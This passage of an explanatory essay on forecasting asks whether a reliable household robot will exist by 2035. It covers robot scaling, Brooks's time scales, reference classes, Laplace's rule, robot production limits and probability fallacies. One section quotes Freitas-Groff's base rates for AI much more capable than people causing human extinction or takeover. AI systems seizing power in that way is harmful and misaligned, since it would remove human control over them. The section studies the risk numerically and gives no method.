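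Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has a different objection to the current approach. He has long argued that imitation won't be enough and that machines need a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of actions. Some robot developers have already moved in this direction. The model in *GE-Act 2.0* predicts what the robot's cameras will see next and then works out the movements. So even if LeCun is right about the need for world models, there could still be a capable robot by 2035. Research on world models also shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of formula. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which builds on an approach LeCun proposed, fitted several scaling laws to smaller models and used them to predict the errors of larger ones. The standard law's predictions were two to three times as far off as those of the best alternative.

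### Could general AI models overtake robot models?

General AI models have improved enormously in recent years, but robots have benefited surprisingly little. Amelia Michael explains why in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (August 2026). Many robot models contain a small vision-language model that interprets instructions and recognises objects. It already does this well enough, and replacing it with a more capable one doesn't improve the robot's movements, which are the harder part.

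Michael thinks this could change abruptly. A general model might control a robot itself, or direct smaller models that handle the robot's balance and grip. It might also build much more realistic simulations, extract movements from existing video, or invent a better way to train robots. With enough progress on any of these, robots could improve without years of data collection, and a forecast based on robot scaling laws would underestimate how fast they improve.

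Michael also gives reasons for doubt. Robots may need information that can only be obtained by recording more physical work. AI coding agents were already very useful by August but hadn't greatly accelerated robotics, which may be evidence of this need. Alternatively, ordinary robot models may become good enough first.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge soon provided some evidence for the first route. Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI had released in September, to control the simulated robot on 14 tasks. Its average score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their robot model. Astra prepared for the contest by practising each task, studying human demonstrations and writing notes for later attempts, rather than by training on robot data in the usual sense.

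The comparison favours Astra, because the team chose tasks on which its own robot model was weak. The simulation also gave Astra almost perfect distance measurements and paused while Astra was thinking, whereas a real pan would keep heating. Attempts took about 17 times as long as the simulated action, so eight ten-minute chores would take nearly 23 hours.

This is still a large advance on the tests in which language models controlled a simulated arm by themselves and completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks, although the tasks and tools were different. Astra sent one goal at a time, such as a position for the gripper, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. A fair test of Michael's argument would run such a system on a real robot, where the surroundings can keep changing while the system works out its next action.

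### Brooks's four time scales

Even if robots learn quickly, they may spread slowly. In August 2026, Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argued that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes:

- *Research*: a new idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- *Hype*: public excitement can grow within months, whether or not the technology works.
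- *Deployment at scale*: software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and hardware takes longer.
- *Reshaping the economy*: this takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment.

Driverless cars are Brooks's main hardware example. In 1987 he attended a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. Twenty years later, a competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, convinced many people that such cars might be practical. Brooks rode in a forerunner of Waymo's robotaxis in 2012. By August 2026, Waymo had a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

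Goldberg says remote operators guide Waymo's cars in unfamiliar situations, so after 39 years the cars might still not count as "unaided" by the running example's definition. However, a car needs to be far more reliable than 95%, because its mistakes can kill people. But a household robot has to pick things up, while a car mostly has to avoid touching them.

It is also unclear which milestones in self-driving cars and home robots correspond. If Figure's 2026 test corresponds to Brooks's ride in 2012, home robots should reach Waymo's present stage 14 years later, in 2040. If the first computer-controlled robot hand, which stacked blocks in 1961, corresponds to the Munich car, they should have reached that stage in 2000. The running example needs only one working prototype, so it depends much more on the first time scale than on the third.

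A reader suggested to Brooks that these cycles were getting shorter, perhaps because of generative AI. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had made in all of his examples.

Recent AI software shows that expecting fast adoption isn't always a mistake. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had hundreds of millions of weekly users within three years, far sooner than Brooks's 20 years. Within about two months of Astra's release, Larchenko and colleagues had it controlling a simulated robot.

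Brooks might answer that ChatGPT spread on phones and computers people already owned, and that companies take longer to reorganise their work around new software. He does say that copying software is nearly free if the machines already exist. Likewise, an overnight update could put a better model on every suitable robot, but it wouldn't help homes that have no robot.

### What to watch for by the end of 2028

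| Dispute | Evidence for faster progress | Evidence for slower progress |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Success on a fixed set of real chores keeps rising with more data, as researchers predicted in advance | Success levels off despite larger models and more varied data |
| Touch | Robots with only cameras reliably handle forks, wet glasses and rubbish bags | Robots with touch sensors do far better after the same training |
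| General models | A new general model runs a real robot at a useful speed in unfamiliar homes, with little new robot data | Such models do well only in simulations that wait for them |
| Deployment | Robots work in ordinary homes for months without remote operators | Companies deliver many robots but still rely on operators for unusual situations |

Repeating Figure's test would also help. If the odds of success rise by the same factor every year, taking the success rate from 56% in September 2026 to 95% at the end of 2035, the rate should be about 71% at the end of 2028. Robots that succeeded 90% of the time on the same chores in new homes would then be well ahead of that schedule, and at 60% they would be behind it. They would also need to make similar progress on the dishes, bathrooms and rubbish, which Figure's test left out.

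## Finding a base rate for something that has never happened

A forecaster who extrapolates from Figure's test is taking the *inside view*, which means forecasting from the details of the case itself. Taking the *outside view* means starting with how often similar things have happened, then adjusting for the details. No robot has ever met the running example's standard, so the forecaster has to decide which other events are similar enough to provide a base rate.

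### One event, many classes

We can classify any event in many ways, and its probability can change with the classification. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this the *reference class problem* in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). The logician John Venn gave the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Smith's estimated chance of living to 61 is much lower if we use records of people with tuberculosis than if we use records of fifty-year-old Englishmen.

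Choosing the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't always identify a single class. There may be good records for Englishmen and for tuberculosis patients, but none for Englishmen with tuberculosis. The narrowest class contains only Smith, who hasn't reached 61 yet, so it can't provide a rate of survival to that age.

Philosophers had mostly treated this as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that other accounts of probability either have the same problem or avoid it only by giving no guidance about which probabilities to hold. He suggests treating conditional probability as the basic idea. Smith then has one probability of surviving given that he is English and fifty, and another given that he has tuberculosis. The two don't conflict, but an insurer still has to pick one to set Smith's premium.

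The household robot raises the same problem because it belongs to several classes. It is a new household machine, a product that companies have attached dates to, and a goal that researchers have pursued for decades. Brooks's figure of 10 to 20 years from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration comes from yet another class.

### How far apart the answers can be

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the chance of an event with even less precedent: human extinction caused by AI much more capable than people within 50 years of its arrival.

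| Reference class | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| Damage from AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 2.3% | Almost 0 to 59% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Other species after a more intelligent species appears | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

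The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Choices within a class matter as much. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived, so a class containing only humans gives 50%. Humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so including them lowers the figure to about 6%. Including all 450 or so primates lowers it to 0.1%, although all three calculations use the same facts about large-animal extinctions.

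The estimate also depends on the averaging method. Across the classes, an ordinary weighted average gives 3.75%, while a geometric average, which is more sensitive to very small numbers, gives 0.03%.

Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a class that suits it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, denying that any suitable class exists for AI-caused extinction. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results can suggest a reasonable range, and that we can at least see which class someone needs to reach a high or low number. Here, the high numbers depend heavily on what humans did to other animals. He calls the exercise rough and its results a starting point. His range for extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That is too wide to settle much, but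 it does put the burden of proof on anyone who starts at 90%.

### Laplace's rule

The inventions row has a further oddity. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, so the raw frequency is zero, and the 3.9% depends heavily on a formula for cases where nothing has happened yet. The best-known formula of this kind is the *rule of succession*, from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n tries with S successes,

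> chance of success on the next try = (S + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumed that every try has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first try, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that the next try succeeds is the success rate you get after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Suppose people have tried to build something for 60 years without success. The chance of another failure next year is 61/62. If that year fails too, the chance of failure in the year after is 62/63, and so on. Over ten years, nearly everything cancels:

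> 61/62 × 62/63 × … × 70/71 = 61/71

That leaves a 10/71 chance of success, or about 14%. But somebody might say that only the last ten years count, because the fifty years of failure before them involved such different methods. The same calculation then gives 10/21, or about 48%, which is more than three times as high.

Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, point out another arbitrary choice. If we treat the last decade as one failed try instead of ten, the chance of success in the next decade is 1/3, not 48%. Their correction treats time as continuous. After T years without success, the chance of success in the next t years is

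> t / (T + t)

This gives 50% after ten years of failure and 14% after 60, however finely we divide the time. It doesn't specify when to start counting. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that the corrected rule is still too optimistic when the record is short and there was good reason to expect a long wait.

### Counting effort as well as years

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, explained why Laplace's rule is too optimistic. Before any work has begun, it gives a project a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within its first ten, and those odds are too high for almost any ambitious research project.

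Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept the structure of the rule but made its assumptions adjustable. His question was whether, by the end of 2036, computer programs would be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and as cheaply. A forecaster has to choose four things:

- the chance of success on the first try
- how quickly failures should lower that chance
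- when to start counting
- what counts as a try

The second choice amounts to changing the number of imaginary successes. Suppose the first-year chance is 1 in 100, and 100 years then pass without success. With one imaginary success, the chance falls to 1 in 200. With ten, which would suit somebody very sure of how hard the problem was, it falls only to 1 in 110. Davidson mostly used one. If the first-year chance is 1 in N, and n years have failed, the chance of success in the next k years is then

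> k / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. For AI, Davidson counted 64 years without success since 1956, when a meeting at Dartmouth College is usually said to have founded the field. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of success in the following 16 years. Setting N to 300, his preferred value, gives 4%.

Davidson based the figure of 300 on several reference classes. Eleven major goals that scientific and engineering fields had achieved took a median of 75 years, which suggested a chance between 1 in 50 and 1 in 300 for the first year. The 1 in 300 figure allowed for failed projects, which such a list leaves out. An unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. He also checked that the method wouldn't predict an implausible number of breakthroughs if applied to every technology that researchers are pursuing, which suggested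 a figure below 1 in 100. He considered all these arguments fairly weak.

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort if a field is growing quickly, so Davidson also defined a try as a 1% increase in the total work ever done on AI. Research in general had grown by about 4.3% a year, but AI research had grown by about 11%, so a year of AI research contained about 2.5 times as many tries as a year of research in general. The 64 past years then count as 160 tries and the 16 future years as 40, which raises the estimated probability from 4% to 8%. Defining tries by increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system raised it to about 15%. After weighing all the versions, he settled on 8%, though anything from 1% to 18% seemed reasonable to him.

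We can do the same for the household robot. If we count from the block-stacking robot hand of 1961, 65 years will have passed without success by the end of 2026, leaving nine before the deadline. If effort had grown at an ordinary 4.3% a year until now but grew by 40% a year from 2027, those nine years would contain as many tries as 72 ordinary years.

| Assumptions | Chance by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|
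| First-year chance of 1 in 300, counting from 1961 | 2% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 50, counting from 1961 | 7% |
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1961 | 12% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 300, with effort growing by 40% a year from 2027 | 17% |
| Laplace's rule, counting only the last ten years | 45% |

Nobody has measured how fast effort on household robots is growing, and hours of training data might be a better measure of that effort than money or the number of researchers. The 40% growth rate is only an example, but using it raises the estimate about sevenfold, so the actual rate is well worth measuring.

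By design, Davidson's method excludes evidence about how close researchers are. That made it a useful starting point in 2021, but anyone who quotes his 8% today leaves out five years of major progress in AI. For the same reason, none of the numbers in the table account for Figure's 56%.

### Splitting the event into parts with precedents

Parts of an unprecedented event have often happened before, and their history can inform an estimate. Nobody has made a million humanoid robots in a year, but manufacturers have often had to multiply their output of complicated machines quickly, and people have built many large factories and gearboxes. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI in April, Denain and Rivière (2026) used this approach. They assumed that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand nearly unlimited, and asked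 how many robots a year the world could be making by the end of 2030.

They started from an estimate of 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Continuing that trend would give about 75 million in 2031, but they don't trust it because current numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing rather than useful work.

Even the number of humanoids made this year is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three counts for the first half of the year: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a figure of more than 40,000 from a Chinese industry leader. If production is still doubling every six months, it should have been about 21,000 in the first half, so the two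 lowest counts fit the trend and the highest is nearly twice the expected number. At that pace, a twofold error in the starting count changes the date of any later milestone by only six months, while an error in the growth rate would matter much more.

For the growth rate, Denain and Rivière looked at past surges in demand.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
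| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 times | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 times | 1.7 |

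They took the usual speed-up to be a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. They also assumed that humanoid production would slow to doubling every nine months and reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Production that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the speed-up gives yearly growth of 3.5- to 5.5-fold. After three years at that rate, production would reach roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

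The range of 1.4 to 2.2 covers four of the six cases. If drones and rubber were included, the forecast would range from about 5 million to more than 300 million. There is good reason to leave out rubber, because the industry began from almost nothing and such fast early growth can't last. Still, including that one case would have raised the top of the forecast tenfold.

### What factories and gearboxes allow

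Denain and Rivière then switched to the inside view and looked for whatever would run out first.

Building factories would mostly add delay. A new factory takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting a car plant can take as little as six months. Tesla's Shanghai factory began trial production eight months after construction started. Denain and Rivière took the planned output of a factory owned by the humanoid maker Agility, cut it by 40% to be cautious, and estimated that making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of floor space. That is around 20 very large factories, which would take 40,000 people to build and up to 120,000 to run. This is a lot for one company but not for the world's car industry.

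Most parts are plentiful, such as cameras, of which the world makes 7 billion a year. The scarce part is the precision *reducer*, a gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. In Denain and Rivière's fairly simple design, each humanoid needs six reducers of one type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, they would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year. Another type of reducer sets the same limit.

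Parts suppliers' current plans should support production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by 2030, and a surge in demand might lead them to expand enough for 5 to 15 million. Considering both factories and parts, Denain and Rivière concluded that 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

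Complex hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) in each hand. If most of the industry copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers, so the same supply would be enough for only a third as many robots. Simple grippers would avoid this and may be good enough for much warehouse work, but fingers would be more useful to a household robot that has to handle forks and wet glasses.

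### Why the two answers differ

The historical method gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year, and the study of factories and parts gives a plausible 5 to 10 million. Much of the gap arises because the historical method applies the faster growth from the first day, while in the study much of 2028 is spent building factories. If production stayed flat in 2028 and then grew at the wartime pace for two years, it would reach about 2.5 to 6 million a year. If it kept doubling every nine months in 2028 before growing at that pace, it would reach about 6 to 15 million.

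Neither method is clearly more trustworthy. The wartime figures already reflect the shortages manufacturers faced and the ways they got round them, while an analyst listing today's obstacles will see the shortages more easily than the solutions. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and nobody is likely to order the makers of industrial gearboxes to abandon their other customers, though demand for a robot that can replace a worker might be larger than anything in the table. The two ranges meet only at about 10 million a year, the bottom of one and the top of the other, and both depend on demand arriving on schedule.

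These production figures assume a leap in ability by the end of 2027, and Denain and Rivière don't say how likely that leap is. Even if production reached 10 million a year by the end of 2030, it would then have to keep doubling about every 11 months for Musk to be on course for a billion humanoids by September 2036.

Their most important omission is robots building robots. They assume that people manage and staff the factories, and expect robot labour to matter only after the first few waves of production. Once it did, growth could be much faster than any of the past cases suggest, because tanks didn't help to make more tanks. By their numbers, making ten million humanoids a year would need at most 120,000 factory workers, so replacing those workers wouldn't speed up production much by itself. To do that, robots would have to build factories faster, or make more reducers and the machines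 that produce them.

Machines that build other machines have a partial precedent in robotic arms, which already help to make other robots. Production of these arms has been doubling only about every eight years. But they do a small part of the work, so this slow growth is weak evidence of how fast production would grow if machines could do nearly all of it.

### Choosing classes without choosing the answer

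Forecasters should write down the classes, and the rule for including a case, before working out any rates, because otherwise it is too easy to find reasons to drop an inconvenient case. Someone forecasting the household robot might decide in advance to include every task at which a robot succeeded about half the time in an unfamiliar setting, and to record how many years it took to reach 95%. The list would have to include tasks that never reached 95%, even though abandoned projects are harder to find than successes such as warehouse picking.

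Using several reference classes shows how much the base rate depends on the choice of class, provided the classes don't overlap much. "Robots", "household robots" and "robots with hands" share so many cases that agreement between their base rates means little. Household machines and robot tasks would overlap much less.

Finally, a forecaster should report the range of estimates as well as the preferred one. The estimates in the robot table run from 2% to 45%, and new evidence doesn't remove that disagreement. Suppose somebody judges Figure's result to be four times as probable if a robot will meet the standard by 2035 as if none will. By Bayes' rule, a starting estimate of 2% rises to about 8%, 12% to about 35%, and 45% to about 77%. Two people could agree completely about the test and still end up on opposite sides of 50% because one began counting in 1961 and the other in 2016.

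## Combining the steps of a scenario and allowing for error in the argument

Base rates for the household robot vary widely with the choice of past cases. Another approach is to split the claim into conditions that must all hold, estimate each one, and multiply. Five conditions would be enough for the running example, if all of them hold by the end of 2035:

1. *Hardware*: somebody makes arms, hands and sensors that are good enough for every chore and don't quickly wear out.
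2. *Dexterity*: robots can handle everything the chores involve, including forks, wet glasses and rubbish bags.
3. *Transfer*: they can do this in homes they have never seen.
4. *Reliability*: they finish 95 of every 100 chores unaided, even if it takes different robots for different chores.
5. *A willing maker*: a company combines all this in one robot and builds at least one.

The probability of all five is

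> P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

Each factor after the first is a probability given that the earlier conditions hold. All the probabilities for the robot here are illustrative. If each of the five factors is 80%, their product is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the robot will probably fail at least one stage even though it is likely to pass each stage it reaches.

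### Steps that share a cause

The five conditions partly depend on the same things, such as how fast AI improves and how much money companies spend, so the word "given" matters in each estimate. People can easily forget it and estimate each condition separately. For example, someone might put dexterity at 80% without assuming anything about hardware.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, each condition has a 95% chance, and if it is slow, each has a 65% chance. The average for each condition is still 80%, but the total is now

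> 0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ = 44%

The total rises because meeting one condition is evidence that progress is fast, which makes the next condition more likely.

| Condition | Chance if the earlier ones hold | Chance that progress is fast, once this one holds too |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 80% | 59% |
| Dexterity | 83% | 68% |
| Transfer | 85% | 76% |
| Reliability | 88% | 82% |
| A willing maker | 90% | 87% |

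Multiplying the middle column gives 44%. The multiplication rule was correct all along, and the mistake was to use 80% five times.

If we don't know how the conditions are related, the separate estimates put only loose limits on the probability that all of them hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the limits for two events. The probability of both is at most the smaller of the two probabilities and at least their sum minus 1. Two conditions at 80% each have a joint probability between 60% and 80%. With five such conditions, the lower limit is zero, because the five 20% chances of failure might never overlap and would then add up to 100%. The robot's failures probably would overlap to some extent, though meeting one condition could make another harder to meet. A hand delicate enough for wet glasses, for example, might wear out sooner.

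The same problem arises when a group averages its forecasts. Suppose one member gives each of five conditions 95% and another gives each 65%. Averaging their answers for each condition and then multiplying gives 33%. Multiplying each member's answers first and then averaging the two results gives 44%. The second method is better if the group thinks that one of the two members is right but doesn't know which.

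### Why detailed stories seem likelier than they are

Adding detail to a claim often makes it sound more probable, even though it can't make it so. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination. When asked which was more probable, 85% chose "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "a bank teller". The first can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how probable it was.

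They found the same pattern in forecasts. In April 1982, half of 245 students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The average was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for the earthquake flood. The second group's question included a cause that the first group may not have thought of.

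Professionals did no better. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul that July, 115 participants estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average was 0.14% for those who saw only that question, and 0.47% for those whose version also included a Soviet invasion of Poland. Each participant saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Someone who reads only the detailed version of a robot forecast, in which a breakthrough in touch sensors leads a car company to build a perfect housekeeper, is in the same position as the second group.

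These experiments don't show how common the error is, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the questions to produce it. The error rate also depends heavily on the wording. When they asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack, 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. The error rate fell to 31% when students also estimated the percentage over 55, to 25% when they gave numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes.

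Later results are mixed. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs*, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated a test of such wordings with 1,032 people and found the effect for Linda. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, reports that it did not appear for a second character, James. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people's characteristics but not about drawing poker chips from bags.

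Counting still seems worth trying with the robot. A forecaster could picture 100 ways the next nine years might go, ask how many include good enough hardware, and then ask how many *of those* also include the dexterity. This makes it hard to give the smaller group a larger number than the group that contains it, and it helps the forecaster remember that the dexterity estimate assumes the hardware is good enough.

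Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but had no effect on their predictions of the team's record.

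Szpunar and Schacter's *Get Real* (2013) tested whether imagining an event repeatedly makes it seem more plausible. Thirty students imagined future encounters that combined people, places and objects they knew. A day later they imagined some of these once and others four times, then rated how plausible each was on a scale from 1 to 5. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.27 to 2.77 for unpleasant events and from 2.47 to 2.81 for pleasant ones. The rise for neutral events, from 2.66 to 2.79, could easily have been due to chance.

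Nobody checked whether the imagined encounters took place, so the higher ratings may have been at least as accurate as the lower ones. The events were also personal, unlike those in most claims about technology. But people who have watched dozens of videos of robots folding towels have pictured a future with such robots many times, and a future with robot armies stirs stronger feelings than one with slightly better robotic arms in warehouses.

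Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if the outcome is hard to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) attributes the effect of imagining to how easily the outcome comes to mind. A cheap gearbox that makes household robots practical is harder to picture than a robot butler, but that is no reason to think it less likely.

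### How splitting a claim can make it look hopeless

Breaking a claim into steps helps keep a good story from seeming too likely, but it can also make the estimate too low. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. By the following spring Trump had survived four of the stages, and he went on to win the nomination.

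In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate three errors. The most important is failing to make each stage's probability conditional on passing the earlier ones. Silver's figures implied that Trump, having passed four stages, would have a 25% chance of passing the last two, but at that point prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start. Using 74% for the last two stages would have raised Silver's total from 1.6% to 4.6%, although some of the 74% reflected news that nobody could have had in 2015.

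Another error is to avoid probabilities close to 100%. Suppose we split the robot's five conditions into 20 smaller ones. To keep the total at 33%, each one needs a probability of about 95%. A cautious forecaster who never goes above 90% will get 0.9²⁰, or 12%, even though the evidence hasn't changed. Arbital's reference article *Multiple stage fallacy* warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this error, because 90% already sounds overconfident to them.

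The third error is to treat one route as the only one. A list that assumes human-like hands, for example, leaves out a robot with simple grippers and a set of special tools. If the listed route has a 33% chance of working, and there is a 10% chance that another route works if that one fails, the total is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.1, or about 40%. Optimists can raise the total by adding routes as easily as pessimists can lower it by adding steps. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each also give about 40%, so someone reluctant to assign any route less than 5% can raise the total by inventing more.

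Yudkowsky advises against multiplying the probabilities of stages at all, which goes too far. In a related online discussion, a forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasting, said its top forecasters multiplied probabilities this way all the time. Others complained that calling the method a fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without finding the mistake in it. Yudkowsky had dismissed a long list of steps for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, in roughly this way.

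Listing the conditions also helps two people who disagree about the robot find out whether they disagree about hands or about companies. They should keep the list short, include only necessary steps, and compare the result with a direct guess at the probability of the whole scenario. If the direct guess is 40% and the steps give 12%, they should recheck at least one of the two.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

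All these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. *Model error* is the chance that it isn't, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. If X happens, A is either true or false, so

> P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, this becomes

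> P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A published estimate is only P(X given A). Suppose a safety report gives a one-in-a-million chance that the machines in a planned self-copying factory will spread out of control. We think there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw in the report, and that the risk would be 5% if there were one:

> 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

That is about 1 in 2,000, or 500 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the answer would be much the same if the report had claimed one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) has a more extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about the risk of the Large Hadron Collider creating a black hole that destroys the Earth, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in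 any human argument.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that didn't include radioactivity because nobody had discovered it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two programs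 used different units. A robot forecast could go wrong in the same ways if success doesn't follow a scaling law, a simulated kitchen is a poor substitute for a real one, or somebody enters the amount of data in hours when the formula uses thousands of hours.

Long arguments have more places for a mistake. One safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, took about 30 steps to arrive at an estimated risk below 2 in a billion per year. Even if the chance of error were only 1 in 10,000 at each step, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

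The analysis did have a gap. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space hadn't destroyed the Earth or the stars we see, but nobody would be around to notice if they had destroyed the Earth. The collider had been running for five years before anyone corrected this. But the corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the argument revealed no danger.

This is a reason to take care with P(X given not A), usually the hardest number to estimate. A flaw in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, so the 5% in the factory example would need support, perhaps from what similar machines had done in trials. Ord and colleagues accept that their method would be absurd if it forbade dropping a pencil. But there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Hansson's test of alternative effects uses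 the same reasoning.

A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose another team reaches the same conclusion about the factory by a different method, also with a 1% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 170,000. A second argument lowers the risk much less if both teams use the same simulator, because a fault in it would affect both arguments.

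The correction lowers high estimates. Suppose somebody extends a trend in test scores and gets a 90% chance that the household robot will arrive by the end of 2035. There is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, perhaps because the tests are too easy, and the robot's chance would then be only 10%:

> 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

If the argument fails, a forecaster can use a base rate instead. For the robot, the earlier estimates of this rate ran from 2% to 45%. With the same 30% chance of a flaw, the 44% from the five conditions becomes anything from 32% to 45%, depending on the base rate. The change is modest compared with the factory's because 44% is not close to 0 or 100%.

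### Reporting a range

After these corrections, a single figure such as 44% looks more exact than the evidence justifies. Some philosophers and statisticians therefore use *imprecise probabilities*, which represent a person's belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise view. When new evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule, and the committee's lowest and highest figures form the new range.

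If each of the robot's five conditions has a probability between 70% and 90%, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is between 0.7⁵ and 0.9⁵, or 17% and 59%. A forecaster who reported only the middle case would hide how much small disagreements about each condition grow when we multiply the probabilities.

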